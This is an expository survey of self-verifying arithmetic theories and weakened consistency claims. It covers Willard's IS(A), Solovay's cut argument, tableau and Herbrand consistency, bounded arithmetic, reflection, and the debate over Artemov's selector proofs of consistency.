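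It follows that no part of PA⁻ proves this either, including Q and the weaker theory R. Pakhomov doubted that R could prove its own consistency for any natural way of stating it, and the 1976 theorem confirms that it cannot for Hilbert-style proofs under one standard way of coding sequences. Pudlák's method does not apply to R. Bezboruah and Shepherdson also sketched the argument for a second coding. Visser proves a version for a third and shows that, under this coding, PA⁻ still cannot prove the toy theory consistent even with the addition of every true sentence stating that an equation, an inequality, or a quantifier-free combination of these holds for all numbers.

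The logician Georg Kreisel dismissed the question for Q because he held that a theory that cannot prove basic facts about proofs has no sentence that expresses its consistency. On this view, Q's failure to prove the usual sentence is of no philosophical interest. Bezboruah and Shepherdson accepted this and presented their theorem as a technical challenge. Visser disagrees, because Con(Q) is a sentence about the natural numbers and there is no reason for its meaning to change with the theory in which one tries to prove it. Visser's answer also matters for the positive results, because IS(A) fails to prove some basic facts about proofs too, so Kreisel's objection would also count against its consistency proof.

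### Solovay's extension

Solovay noticed that a theory needs far less than Q for Pudlák's argument to work. It is enough that every number has a successor and that addition and multiplication, treated as relations between three numbers, obey their usual laws. Solovay never published the theorem. Willard reconstructs the proof in an appendix, using a sequence of smaller and smaller cuts:

- J₀ contains the numbers v for which v + u exists for every u. If v + u exists, so does its successor, which is (v + 1) + u. Hence J₀ contains v + 1 whenever it contains v.
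- J₁ contains the numbers v in J₀ for which v × u exists and lies in J₀ whenever u is in J₀.
- J₂ contains the numbers v in J₁ for which, whenever u is in J₁, there is a number in J₁ about as long as the length of v times the length of u. Here "length" means the number of binary digits.

Addition is total within J₀. If x and y are both in J₀ and u is any number, then x + u exists, and so does y + (x + u), which equals (x + y) + u. So x + y is also in J₀. Similar reasoning shows that multiplication is total within J₁. J₂ provides enough room to substitute one expression into another. Replacing a variable throughout a formula of length m with a term of length n can produce a formula of length about m × n.

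A sentence is J₂-provable if some number in J₂ codes a Hilbert-style proof of it. J₂-provability satisfies all three derivability conditions, so a consistent theory cannot prove that no number in J₂ codes a proof of 0=1. It therefore cannot prove the stronger claim that no number at all does.

ISREF(A) avoids the impossibility result because this construction fails at its first step. Without a total successor function, J₀ is not guaranteed to contain v + 1 whenever it contains v.

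### The limit for tableau proofs

Solovay's argument relies on proving facts about cuts once and then combining them by modus ponens. Tableaux do not allow this, so logicians took about twenty years to find other arguments for tableaux.

The question arose for IΔ₀, which extends Q with induction for bounded formulas, in which every quantifier has an explicit limit such as "for all x ≤ t". Jeff Paris and Alex Wilkie were looking for a Π1 sentence that becomes provable when the axiom that 2^x exists for every x is added to IΔ₀. Hilbert-style consistency, the obvious candidate, does not work because even the stronger theory does not prove the Hilbert-style consistency of Q. Adamowicz and Zdanowski (2007) recall this theorem of Wilkie and Paris in *Lower bounds for the provability of Herbrand consistency in weak arithmetics*.

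The stronger theory does prove that IΔ₀ has no cut-free proof of a contradiction, where "cut-free" covers tableaux and other methods without modus ponens. ("Cut" here is a rule for using lemmas, unrelated to definable cuts.) *Herbrand Consistency of Some Arithmetical Theories* (Salehi, 2010) recounts that Paris and Wilkie presumed IΔ₀ itself does not prove this, but that nobody could show it at the time.

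Zofia Adamowicz took the first step in a 1999 manuscript on tableau proofs in IΔ₀ + Ω₁. The axiom Ω₁ states that a function growing roughly like x^(log x) is total. Adamowicz and Zbierski then proved a similar theorem for Herbrand proofs in IΔ₀ + Ω₂, where Ω₂ states that a still faster-growing function is total. A Herbrand proof replaces each existence claim with a function symbol that names an example, then uses propositional logic alone to derive a contradiction from finitely many quantifier-free instances of the axioms. In 2002 Willard confirmed Paris and Wilkie's presumption for tableau proofs in IΔ₀, in *How to extend the semantic tableaux and cut-free versions of the second …*. The paper also comes close to covering Q itself. It shows that no consistent extension of Q plus a particular Π1 theorem of IΔ₀ proves its own tableau consistency.

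Adamowicz also found a method based on shrinking numbers. If the theory proved its own Herbrand consistency, then whenever one model contained a number with a certain bounded property, another model would contain a number with that property only about as large as the logarithm of the first. But Adamowicz had also shown that such shrinking is impossible for some properties, so the theory cannot prove its own Herbrand consistency. Salehi extended the method to IΔ₀ + Ω₁ and, with an adjusted definition of Herbrand consistency, to IΔ₀. In 2010 Salehi still listed cut-free consistency for Q as an open problem.

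For some theories the limit is sharp. *Lower and upper bounds for the provability of Herbrand consistency in weak arithmetics* (2011) restricts the consistency claim to proofs whose terms are nested to a limited depth. IΔ₀ + Ω₁ can prove the claim if the depth is at most a logarithm iterated four times. If the bound is instead a logarithm iterated three times, multiplied by a constant slightly above 1, a variant of the claim is unprovable.

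### How many lemmas are too many?

Tableau proofs cannot use lemmas, but a system can still verify its own consistency when its proofs may use lemmas in a limited way. In *An exploration of the partial respects in which an axiom system …*, Willard (2005) allows a proof to be a list of tableaux, each of which can use the conclusions of earlier ones as extra axioms. These conclusions must be Π1 sentences or Σ1 sentences (the latter state that a number with some checkable property exists). A version of IS(A) can include an axiom stating its own consistency for proofs of this kind and remain consistent, as long as the axioms of A are true.

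The limit on lemmas fits well with Solovay's argument. "Addition is total" has the form "for all x and y there is a z", which is a Π2 sentence, one step more complex than Π1. The definition of J₀ also begins "for every u there is a z". A proof restricted to Π1 and Σ1 lemmas therefore cannot reuse facts about J₀ as Solovay's argument requires.

Excluded middle brings unrestricted lemmas back. Suppose we have a tableau for φ and another for φ → ψ, and want one for ψ. With excluded middle as an axiom, we can build it as follows:

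1. Write ¬ψ at the top, as usual.
2. Add the axiom "φ or ¬φ" and split the tableau into a branch with φ and a branch with ¬φ.
3. Under φ, copy the tableau for φ → ψ. It derives a contradiction from φ and ¬ψ, which are both on the branch.
4. Under ¬φ, copy the tableau for φ, which derives a contradiction from ¬φ.

The result is about as long as the two original tableaux together, as in a proof by modus ponens. Solovay's argument then applies. Willard concludes that a theory is inconsistent if it recognises successor as total, proves the usual laws of addition and multiplication, and proves its own consistency for tableaux of this kind.

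Ordinary tableaux already prove every instance of "φ or ¬φ", so adding these sentences as axioms yields no new theorems, but it makes some proofs much shorter. The self-consistency axiom is about which numbers code proofs, so shortening the proofs changes its meaning. Willard's 2020 paper also reports that when only some instances become axioms, self-verification remains possible if φ is always a bounded formula, but not if φ can be any Π2 sentence. Willard conjectures that it remains possible for Π1 sentences. The main results also hold for resolution, a proof method common in automated theorem provers.

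### Equivalent axioms with opposite results

Two sets of axioms for IΔ₀ can have the same theorems and still differ in whether one can add a self-consistency axiom without causing a contradiction. Willard, in *A Counter-Intuitive Incompleteness Property of the Axiom System IΣ0*, compares axiomatisations of IΔ₀, also called IΣ₀. No consistent theory whose axioms include the usual induction axioms proves its own Herbrand consistency. Willard's alternative allows induction only for formulas in which every quantifier's bound is a single variable, and adds some simple Π1 sentences to recover the missing theorems. This version has a consistent extension that proves its own Herbrand consistency.

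The length of formulas explains the difference. For example, with the usual bounds, one can say that some y up to 2^(2^K) has a certain property in about K steps, where x₀ is at most 2, x₁ is at most x₀², x₂ is at most x₁², and so on. If the bounds must be single variables, one has to write out 2^(2^K), which has about 2^K binary digits. An induction axiom with n symbols in the usual system may therefore need a proof of length about 2^n in the alternative. The two systems are equivalent, but neither can prove that they are, and Willard's argument depends on this.

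The published version, *Some specially formulated axiomizations for IΣ0 manage to evade the Herbrandized version of the second incompleteness theorem* (2009), is compatible with the bottom row of the table. Willard notes that theories of this type can verify their Herbrand consistency but not their tableau consistency, since Herbrand proofs can be exponentially longer than tableaux. These theories also prove that multiplication is total rather than assuming it as an axiom. This matters because a cut-free proof can use only axioms.

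How proofs are coded can also move the boundary. Usually a number N codes a proof of about log N digits. Willard also considers a version of IS(A) in which N codes a proof of roughly N digits, which a computer could print in N steps. This version can safely recognise successor as total, but becomes inconsistent if it recognises addition as total.

### Bounded arithmetic

IΔ₀, which Rohit Parikh introduced in 1971, belongs to bounded arithmetic, a family of theories that logicians use to study what one can prove with feasible computations. As *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) explains, if IΔ₀ proves that for every x there is a y with some bounded property, it also proves that such a y exists below some fixed polynomial in x.

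Buss later arranged stronger theories of this kind in a hierarchy, S¹₂, S²₂ and so on, whose union is S₂. The functions that S¹₂ proves total, when defined by formulas of a suitable form, are exactly those computable in polynomial time. Higher levels correspond to higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP.

Nobody has proved that the levels of Buss's hierarchy are all different. Gödel's theorem suggests trying to separate them by finding a consistency statement that one level proves and a lower level does not. S¹₂ does not prove its own Hilbert-style consistency, but the higher levels do not prove it either, since by Wilkie and Paris's theorem it is unprovable even with exponentiation. Herbrand consistency can also be too strong. *On the Herbrand notion of consistency for finitely axiomatizable fragments of bounded arithmetic theories*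 (Kołodziejczyk, 2006) presents a finitely axiomatised fragment whose Herbrand consistency is unprovable even in the union of a series of bounded theories, most of them stronger than S₂.

Logicians therefore turned to weaker systems, such as PV, Stephen Cook's theory of polynomial-time functions, whose statements are all equations. Samuel Buss and Aleksandar Ignjatović proved that S¹₂ does not prove the consistency of a version of PV without induction. *Consistency proof of a fragment of PV with substitution in bounded arithmetic* (Yamagata, 2014) then proved in S²₂ that a purely equational version of PV without induction is consistent. Together the two results do not separate S¹₂ from S²₂, because Buss and Ignjatović's version also includes propositional logic and some extra axioms.

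Beckmann and Yamagata (2022), in *On proving consistency of equational theories in Bounded Arithmetic*, proved the equational version consistent in S¹₂ itself, so this pair of results cannot give a separation. Terms in a short derivation can have values too long for S¹₂ to handle, so the proof uses approximate values, in which an asterisk stands for an unknown part. For example, \*01 stands for any binary string that ends in 01. Derivable equations respect these approximations, which rules out a derivation of 0=1 because the two sides end in different digits. S¹₂ can therefore prove the consistency of a system without induction when the system has only equations, but not when it also has propositional logic and Buss and Ignjatović's further axioms.

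Recent progress on the hierarchy has come from complexity theory. *Parallelism and Adaptivity in Student-Teacher Witnessing* (2026) separates several closely related bounded theories, under the unproved assumption that certain classes in the polynomial hierarchy differ in a strong sense. *Forcing in bounded arithmetic and set theory* (October 2026) still described separating S¹₂ from S₂ as one of the field's main problems.

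## What does such a theory lose, and what is its proof worth?

A theory that stays within these limits can prove its own consistency, but it proves less than usual about programs and can conclude less from its own proofs.

### Programs that always finish

IS(A) proves that any two numbers have a sum, but not that any two numbers have a product. It therefore cannot prove that a program for long multiplication halts on every input. To state in arithmetic that the program always halts, we say that for all x and y, some number codes a complete record of the run. The record includes the product, so its code is at least as large as the product. If IS(A) could prove that this record always exists, it could also prove that the product always exists. ISREF(A) cannot even prove that a program that adds 1 to its input always halts.

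The general rule resembles Parikh's result for IΔ₀. If IS(A) proves that for every x there is a y with some checkable property, then such a y always exists below cx + d, for some fixed c and d. For example, if A is Peano arithmetic, IS(A) proves that there are infinitely many primes, because there is always a prime between x and 2x. It does not prove that every number has a square.

The theory loses little for calculations of a fixed size. Willard notes that, for each particular k, it can prove that any two numbers below 2^k have a product. With k = 64, this covers the whole numbers that a 64-bit processor handles. Willard also defines two total functions that return the left and right halves of a product's digits. In decimal notation, they would turn 99 × 99 = 9,801 into 98 and 01. Many processors store large products in two halves like this. However, the theory has no single theorem stating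 that any two numbers, whatever their size, have a product.

Another loss is that IS(A)'s proof of its own consistency covers tableau proofs but not Hilbert-style proofs, which can use lemmas freely. IS(A) is consistent for Hilbert-style proofs too, but by Solovay's theorem it cannot prove this.

### Consistency without reflection

A consistent theory with basic arithmetic proves no false Π1 sentence. If it did, it could also refute the sentence by calculating a counterexample, which would make it inconsistent. Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument.

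A self-verifying theory can prove its own consistency and still lack the reflection principle for Π1 sentences, which says that every Π1 sentence the theory proves is true. The usual argument from consistency to reflection takes a calculation showing that a Π1 sentence is false, turns it into a proof of the sentence's negation, and joins that to the proof of the sentence to get a contradiction. IS(A) cannot in general apply this argument to itself, because both steps can require larger numbers than IS(A) can show to exist.

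Willard proves that this gap is unavoidable. No consistent theory that proves Peano arithmetic's Π1 theorems, in the language of subtraction and division, can prove the reflection principle for every Π1 sentence. This holds even if the theory does not prove that every number has a successor. The proof uses the sentence Θ, which amounts to "there is no proof of this sentence":

1. Suppose the theory proves "if Θ has a proof, then Θ".
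2. If Θ has no proof, then Θ holds, because this is what Θ means. If Θ has a proof, then Θ holds by reflection.
3. The theory can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves Θ.
4. It can then confirm by calculation that Θ has a proof, which refutes Θ. The theory is therefore inconsistent.

The argument needs only self-reference and the ability to check particular proofs, so it also applies to Pakhomov's set theory.

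Reflection matters when we know that a proof exists but do not have it. The theory can derive a sentence directly from its proof, but if it has established only that some number codes such a proof, it has no general way to conclude that the sentence is true.

### Reflection for tangible numbers

Willard recovers part of what is missing with the tangibility reflection principle. For a sentence Ψ, let Ψˣ be the same sentence with each unbounded "for all numbers" changed to "for all numbers up to x". Claims that a number exists remain unrestricted. The principle for Ψ is:

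For every x, if some number codes a proof of Ψ and x is tangible, then Ψˣ holds.

A number is tangible if sufficiently larger numbers exist. In ISREF(A), x is tangible if x + 2 exists. Willard also describes a variant of IS(A) with stronger self-consistency axioms, in which x is tangible if (x + 1)⁵ exists. Every natural number is tangible by either definition. The theories can prove this for each particular number, but they cannot prove the general statement.

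For example, suppose the variant of IS(A) has established that there is a proof of "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". It can conclude that this is true of all even numbers up to 10^100, because it can prove that (10^100 + 1)⁵ exists, a number with only 501 decimal digits. Nobody could check all these cases one by one. The theory can do the same for any other limit someone writes down, but it cannot conclude that the claim is true of all even numbers.

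If Ψ only claims that some number with a checkable property exists, there is nothing to restrict, so Ψˣ is the same as Ψ. The theory therefore has full reflection for such sentences. For example, if it proves that some proof shows a certain program halts on a given input, it can conclude that the program halts. The restriction also leaves the sentence 0=1 unchanged, so the theory's consistency follows from the reflection principle.

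ISREF(A) proves that if y codes a proof of Ψ, then Ψ holds for all numbers up to y − 1. This is extremely close to the limit, because no consistent theory of this kind can prove the same for all numbers up to y. The reason involves a sentence Θ, which states that no number codes a proof of Θ. If y codes a proof of Θ, then y is a counterexample to Θ, so Θ cannot hold for all numbers up to y. A theory that proved the stronger principle could therefore conclude that no number codes a proof of Θ. It would then have proved Θ and would be inconsistent.

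A project report on the grant database Grantome describes another of Willard's substitutes. If the theory proves X, it can conclude X\*, a sentence that is in fact equivalent to X, although only a stronger theory can prove the equivalence. This works even for sentences like Θ.

### Why the self-proof is not evidence

An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, as *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* notes, so it also proves its own consistency. A consistent theory may have no such proof, so finding one cannot make it more likely that a theory is consistent. If the theory contains enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply, the proof shows that the theory is inconsistent.

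Adding a true consistency statement to a theory can make the theory inconsistent. Oxford University Press (2016) published a short argument for this. Let T be the consistent theory that adds the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic. T proves its own inconsistency, because any contradiction in Peano arithmetic would also be a contradiction in T. Adding the true sentence Con(T) therefore makes T inconsistent, while adding the false sentence ¬Con(T) leaves it consistent. For readers who doubt that Peano arithmetic is consistent, Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, suggests using Robinson arithmetic instead.

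Willard's self-consistency axiom needs a separate argument that it is safe, and that argument uses stronger assumptions than IS(A) does. According to Willard, Peano arithmetic can prove that if A is consistent, then so is IS(A). When A is Peano arithmetic, however, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that A is consistent. Willard says that people supply this assumption themselves, because they believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

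Someone who shares this belief can conclude that IS(A) is consistent without using its proof about itself. That proof also gives doubters no reason to trust the theory, because one of the import axioms already amounts to the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

### What did Hilbert want?

In 1925 Hilbert called the paradoxes that had appeared in mathematics "in the long run intolerable". He wanted to prove that mathematics with infinite sets was free of them, using only elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, which even a sceptic would accept. He never asked for a theory that proves its own consistency. The proof he wanted would have been evidence because its methods were more secure than the theory it was about.

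Gödel's theorem matters for this aim because if a theory cannot prove its own consistency, no weaker part of it can either, as *what if peano is inconsistent* (2011) explains. Gödel was cautious at first, writing in 1931 that there might be finite proofs that his formal system could not express.

Willard sees self-verifying theories as a partial success for Hilbert's programme, and estimated in 2018 that about 97% of the programme's initial goals were infeasible. In support, Willard cites the logician Gerald Sacks, who recalled Gödel saying that the programme was still "very much alive", and the motto on Hilbert's tombstone, "We must know: we will know". But the motto comes from a lecture about whether every mathematical problem can be solved, which Hilbert gave in Königsberg on September 8, 1930, the day after Gödel's announcement there.

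This defence of IS(A) fails because Hilbert wanted to derive the consistency of strong theories from weaker assumptions, while IS(A) assumes both A's consistency and its own.

### Does a reasoner need confidence in itself?

Willard's other defence does not depend on Hilbert. Willard writes that the goal was to find a theory that can safely contain a built-in assumption of its own consistency, rather than to prove consistency in the most demanding sense.

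Willard's motivating question is how people find the energy and desire to think and prove theorems when no conventional theory can assume its own consistency. Willard suggests that a thinker can at least assume that whatever they prove is true for numbers of reasonable size. The grant report calls this kind of confidence "instinctive faith".

The mathematical part of this reply is correct. Some theories can contain the assumption without becoming inconsistent, which is a real discovery, and the safety theorem is not trivial even though the self-proof takes only one line.

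The psychological part is much weaker. Willard presents it as a conjecture, with little evidence. Mathematicians have worked with Peano arithmetic for more than a century, although it cannot prove its own consistency. They believe that any two numbers have a product, and they use lemmas freely. A theory that gives up either is a poor model of how they trust their own reasoning.

Willard argues that engineers can do without total multiplication because repeated squaring soon produces numbers that nobody could write down. Starting from 2, about 266 squarings give a number with more binary digits than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10^80). Willard puts this at just over 100 squarings, but 100 squarings give only about 10^30 digits. This is a good reason to think the loss is tolerable, but it does not show that the self-proof is useful.

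Willard suggests one use for such a proof. A later version of the self-consistency axiom rules out having proofs of both a Π1 sentence and its negation. This is stronger than ruling out a proof of 0=1, because a weak theory may be unable to join the two proofs into one. Once a program using this theory has proved a Π1 sentence, it can conclude that searching for a refutation is pointless. But a programmer could get the same behaviour by telling the program to stop searching once it finds a proof.

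### Is a derivation worth more than an axiom?

Pakhomov calls Willard's theories "not completely natural" because the diagonal lemma is used to construct some of their axioms. H<ω proves its own consistency from axioms about sets, and one could accept those axioms without having thought about consistency.

The objection about evidence still applies, since an inconsistent H<ω would also prove its own consistency. But Pakhomov's derivation contains a reason that people can assess for themselves, which is that any finite set of the axioms has a finite model. This reasoning is convincing because it also works in ordinary mathematics. The self-consistency axiom of IS(A) contains no such reason, so Willard has to supply one separately.

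Pakhomov's derivation is therefore more informative than Willard's axiom, because it shows that the axioms of H<ω are strong enough to reproduce a good argument for their own consistency. But H<ω proves much less about numbers than IS(A) can. IS(A) can prove all the Π1 theorems of Peano arithmetic, while the higher-order version of Pakhomov's theory H proves only those Π1 sentences that elementary arithmetic can prove for numbers with towers.

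## Can a strong theory verify itself if the claim is weakened instead?

One can keep all of Peano arithmetic and weaken the consistency claim, whereas Willard and Pakhomov keep the claim and weaken the theory. Peano arithmetic proves that each finite part of itself is consistent. For any given length, it proves that it has no contradiction shorter than that. It also proves that 0=1 is unprovable under some unusual definitions of "provable". Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, argues that it even proves its own consistency in the original sense of the word.

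### Every instance without the general claim

A theory can prove every instance of a claim without proving the claim in general. Robinson arithmetic provides a small example. Write Sx for the number after x. Two of the axioms define addition:

x + 0 = x

x + Sy = S(x + y)

The theory proves 0 + n = n for each particular n. The first axiom gives 0 + 0 = 0, the second then gives 0 + 1 = S(0 + 0) = 1, and so on. A simple program can write out the proof for any n.

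Robinson arithmetic does not prove that 0 + x = x for all x. The equation fails in a model that adds two extra objects, a and b, called non-standard numbers, to the natural numbers. Each is its own successor. In this model, x + a = b and x + b = a for every x, while a + n = a and b + n = b for every ordinary number n. Both addition axioms still hold. For example, x + Sa = x + a = b, and S(x + a) = Sb = b. But 0 + a is b, not a. One can define multiplication for a and b so that the remaining axioms hold too.

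Peano arithmetic proves 0 + x = x by induction, but it does not prove Con(PA), the statement that no number codes a proof of 0=1, even though it can verify this for each n separately. As Grobner (2026) explains in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, some model of Peano arithmetic therefore contains a non-standard number that satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0=1", although no actual proof corresponds to that number.

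### Each finite part is consistent

Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms because it has a separate induction axiom for each formula. Andrzej Mostowski showed that the theory proves the consistency of each finite set of these axioms. Logicians call this property reflexivity.

The natural way to prove a set of axioms consistent is to show that every line of every proof is true. Tarski's theorem rules out a formula that defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but for each n there is a formula Trₙ that defines truth for sentences of complexity up to n, measured by how their quantifiers alternate. For a finite set F of axioms, the argument inside Peano arithmetic goes as follows:

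1. Any proof of 0=1 from F can be rewritten without lemmas, so that every formula in it is built from parts of the axioms.
2. The complexity of these formulas stays below some fixed n, so Trₙ applies to all of them.
3. The axioms in F are true according to Trₙ, and the rules of logic preserve truth.
4. 0=1 is not true according to Trₙ, so it is not the last line.

Each choice of F may need a larger n and therefore a different formula Trₙ. No single proof covers every case. Peano arithmetic proves that any proof uses only finitely many axioms, so if it could also prove the single sentence "every finite part is consistent", it would prove Con(PA). Gödel's theorem rules out a proof of that sentence but not the separate results, because each of those concerns a theory weaker than Peano arithmetic. It also follows that no finite part of Peano arithmetic proves all of its theorems, because that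 part would then prove its own consistency.

Set theory behaves the same way. Chow (2019) points out in *Forward* that ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) proves that any finite set of its own axioms has a model.

### No short contradictions

Let Con(T, n) be the statement that no proof of 0=1 in T has n or fewer symbols. T can prove this for any particular n without contradicting Gödel's theorem, since the proof can check every string of up to n symbols. Such a proof grows exponentially with n, which raises the question of how much shorter a proof can be.

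Pavel Pudlák showed that, for a wide class of theories, T has a proof of Con(T, n) whose length is at most polynomial in n. The method again uses partial definitions of truth. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák also showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) gives sharper bounds for certain theories with finitely many axioms, in a proof system with a rule for naming an object that is known to exist. Up to constant factors, the shortest proof then has at least n/(log n)² symbols and at most n.

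*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) presents another proof of Gödel's theorem, based on the lower bound. Suppose T proved the general statement that Con(T, n) holds for all n. Then T could prove any instance by substituting a numeral, which takes only about log n symbols. For n = 10^100, the numeral has 101 digits, but if ε were ½, a proof of that instance would need at least 10^50 symbols. For large enough n, the short proof would violate the lower bound, so T does not prove the general statement.

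Chow's *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) imagines a sceptic who finds only such bounded statements meaningful. A short proof of Con(PA, n) in a weak system that the sceptic trusts, with n near the length of the longest proof anyone could write down, should persuade them that looking for a contradiction is a waste of time. But Pudlák and others conjecture that in weak systems the length of these proofs grows faster than any polynomial in n. If so, any proof one could show the sceptic would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

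Pudlák also conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of the stronger theory T + Con(T). Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov's *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that Peano arithmetic does have such proofs for a weaker extension of itself, which adds an axiom called "slow consistency". This axiom asserts the consistency of larger and larger parts of Peano arithmetic, but only as far as a certain function is defined. The function grows so fast that Peano arithmetic does not prove it is defined for every input.

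### Changing what "provable" means

Another approach is to keep the form of Con(T) and change the provability predicate inside it. In Grobner's deliberately crude example, a sentence is provable\* if it is provable and is not 0=1. The provable\* sentences of a consistent theory are exactly its usual theorems, and T trivially proves that 0=1 is not provable\*.

The derivability condition that fails here is D2, closure under modus ponens. The sentence 0=0 is provable\*. If T is inconsistent, then 0=0 → 0=1 is also provable\*, but 0=1 never is. So if T could prove D2 for this predicate, it could prove its own consistency in the ordinary sense, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

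Rosser's predicate, which ignores any proof of A that comes after a proof of ¬A, satisfies D1 if T is consistent. D2 can fail because T cannot rule out its own inconsistency, in which case every sentence has a proof and only the order matters. The proofs of A and A → B might then come before the proofs of their negations, while the proof of ¬B comes before that of B. Toshiyasu Arai showed in 1990 that one can order the proofs so that D2 holds. Other orderings make D3 hold, but none makes both hold, because Gödel's theorem would then apply.

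Solomon Feferman's version, from 1960, changes which axioms count. A sentence is Feferman-provable if, for some n, the first n axioms of Peano arithmetic prove it and are consistent with one another. Peano arithmetic easily proves that 0=1 is not Feferman-provable, since consistent axioms do not prove 0=1. The other conditions work out as follows:

- D1 holds because of reflexivity. If Peano arithmetic proves A from its first n axioms, it also proves that those axioms are consistent.
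- D2 holds because, of two consistent initial lists of axioms, the longer one contains the shorter.
- D3 fails. Suppose the first n axioms prove A and are consistent. To show that this fact is itself Feferman-provable, one has to prove that those axioms are consistent. By Gödel's theorem, once n is large enough, they cannot prove this themselves. The proof needs further axioms, and Peano arithmetic cannot rule out that the longer list is inconsistent.

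Neither predicate shows whether a theory is consistent. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, Feferman's definition would stop at the last consistent list of axioms, and 0=1 would still not be Feferman-provable. Heck (2019) points out in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* that Robinson arithmetic even proves the Rosser consistency of many inconsistent theories.

### Artemov's argument

Artemov keeps the ordinary definition of provability and argues that Con(PA) is the wrong sentence to express PA's consistency. *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) proposed the idea, and *Provability of Consistency* (2026) states it most fully.

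Consistency, Artemov says, is a claim about actual derivations, which are finite lists of formulas. Hilbert understood a general statement of this kind as one that asserts something whenever a particular numeral is given. But the quantifier "for all x" in Con(PA) also covers the non-standard numbers in other models of Peano arithmetic, and Con(PA) fails in some models only because of them. Artemov therefore represents consistency by a scheme, an infinite list with one sentence for each number:

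0 does not code a proof of 0=1; 1 does not code a proof of 0=1; 2 does not code a proof of 0=1; and so on.

Adding this list to Peano arithmetic does not yield new theorems, but adding Con(PA) does. Artemov calls it a "strengthening fallacy" to conclude that consistency is unprovable because Con(PA) is.

What would it mean to prove an infinite list of sentences? Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, concedes that proving each sentence separately is not enough, because it leaves open whether the theory can establish that all these proofs exist. Artemov asks for a selector proof, which has two parts:

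- a selector, a computable function s that takes n and returns a proof of the nth sentence
- a verifier, a single proof in Peano arithmetic that s succeeds for every n.

Artemov argues that mathematicians already use such proofs. For example, complete induction lets one assume a property for all numbers below x when proving it for x. Textbooks derive this principle for an arbitrary formula by applying ordinary induction to a slightly different formula. Peano arithmetic cannot state the principle for all formulas in a single sentence, so the textbook argument is a recipe for infinitely many proofs, together with a reason why it works.

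The selector for consistency combines this idea with reflexivity. Given a derivation D, it finds a finite part of Peano arithmetic containing all the axioms in D, writes out the proof that this part is consistent, and concludes that D does not end in 0=1. Peano arithmetic can verify that the procedure always works. It therefore proves:

For every x, s(x) codes a proof that x does not code a proof of 0=1.

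This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because Con(PA) does not follow. To infer "x does not code a proof of 0=1" from "it is provable that x does not code a proof of 0=1", for all x at once, Peano arithmetic would need a reflection principle that it does not have.

*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows that if all the proofs a selector returns use axioms from one finite part of Peano arithmetic, then Peano arithmetic also proves the general claim. Artemov concludes that Gödel's theorem rules out only consistency proofs of this restricted kind. The selector for consistency is not restricted in this way because more complex derivations require more induction axioms.

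### Does Con(PA) say too much?

Nobody in the debate disputes the mathematics. Chow, replying to the 2019 preprint, said that such results had long been known and saw no new philosophical insight. Grobner, who extends Artemov's construction to ZF and many other theories, also says that much of the construction's technical content is already in Pudlák's work on bounded consistency.

Heck (2019), in *Forward*, objects that non-standard models help explain why Con(PA) is unprovable but have nothing to do with what it means. Its variables range over the natural numbers, and it is true exactly when Peano arithmetic is consistent. Heck adds that the Paris–Harrington principle, a true statement about colourings of finite sets, also fails in some models of Peano arithmetic, and nobody concludes that its usual formalisation is wrong.

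In *Forward*, a reply to Chow, Artemov (2019) had already accepted that Con(PA) is adequate when read as a statement about the ordinary numbers. Artemov sees a problem only when one asks about provability, which depends on all models. Artemov compares the non-standard "proof" of 0=1 to the number i, which is not a real number and so should not be cited as a reason why "x² + 1 has no real root" is unprovable.

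Heck's objection is the stronger one. Every true but unprovable sentence fails in some non-standard model, so the argument against Con(PA) would apply to all of them. Artemov's 2026 paper lists the Paris–Harrington principle and the totality of the Goodstein function among the statements that Peano arithmetic proves by selectors. Both are standard examples of statements that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, but they would count as provable if selector proofs counted as proofs of the general statements.

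*Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (Artemov 2025) offers a proof in Peano arithmetic that consistency is equivalent to the scheme. But the proof formalises "the scheme holds" as the single sentence "every instance of the scheme is true", which it shows is equivalent to Con(PA). Peano arithmetic therefore cannot prove that every instance is true, only that every instance is provable.

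### How much does a selector proof establish?

Heck's other main objection is that the provable statement is too weak to be interesting. A modest fragment of Peano arithmetic proves, for every theory T containing Robinson arithmetic, that T proves each sentence in its own consistency scheme. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including that any given n does not code a proof of 0=1. If T is consistent, n does not code such a proof, and T can prove this by calculation. The argument works even for Peano arithmetic with 0=1 added as an axiom.

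Artemov replied that Heck had misunderstood the proposal, and that the preprint had rejected this notion as an account of consistency. Heck answered that Artemov's proof in the preprint was still just an informal proof of the same statement.

The 2024 paper draws the distinction more carefully. It describes a "fake" selector that checks whether n codes a proof of 0=1 and, if so, uses the contradiction to derive the opposite. Artemov agrees that this selector proves the scheme but denies that it proves consistency, because a genuine proof must also be a sound informal argument that explains why D contains no contradiction. Artemov answers the complaint that this brings in an informal judgement by arguing that Gödel's theorem needs one too, since we can tell only by such a judgement that Con(PA) expresses consistency and Rosser's sentence does not.

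That is a fair comparison, but it leaves the formal result with little to contribute. Gadsby proves that, for any property F that a calculation can check, Peano arithmetic has a selector proof of F exactly when it proves

if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then F holds for every number.

When F is "does not code a proof of 0=1", this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then Peano arithmetic is consistent". Any reassurance has to come from the informal argument, which uses the axioms of Peano arithmetic to show that those same axioms are true. In one version in the 2024 paper, the proof that D contains no contradiction uses D to prove the formulas in D, so someone who suspected that D contained a contradiction would learn nothing from it.

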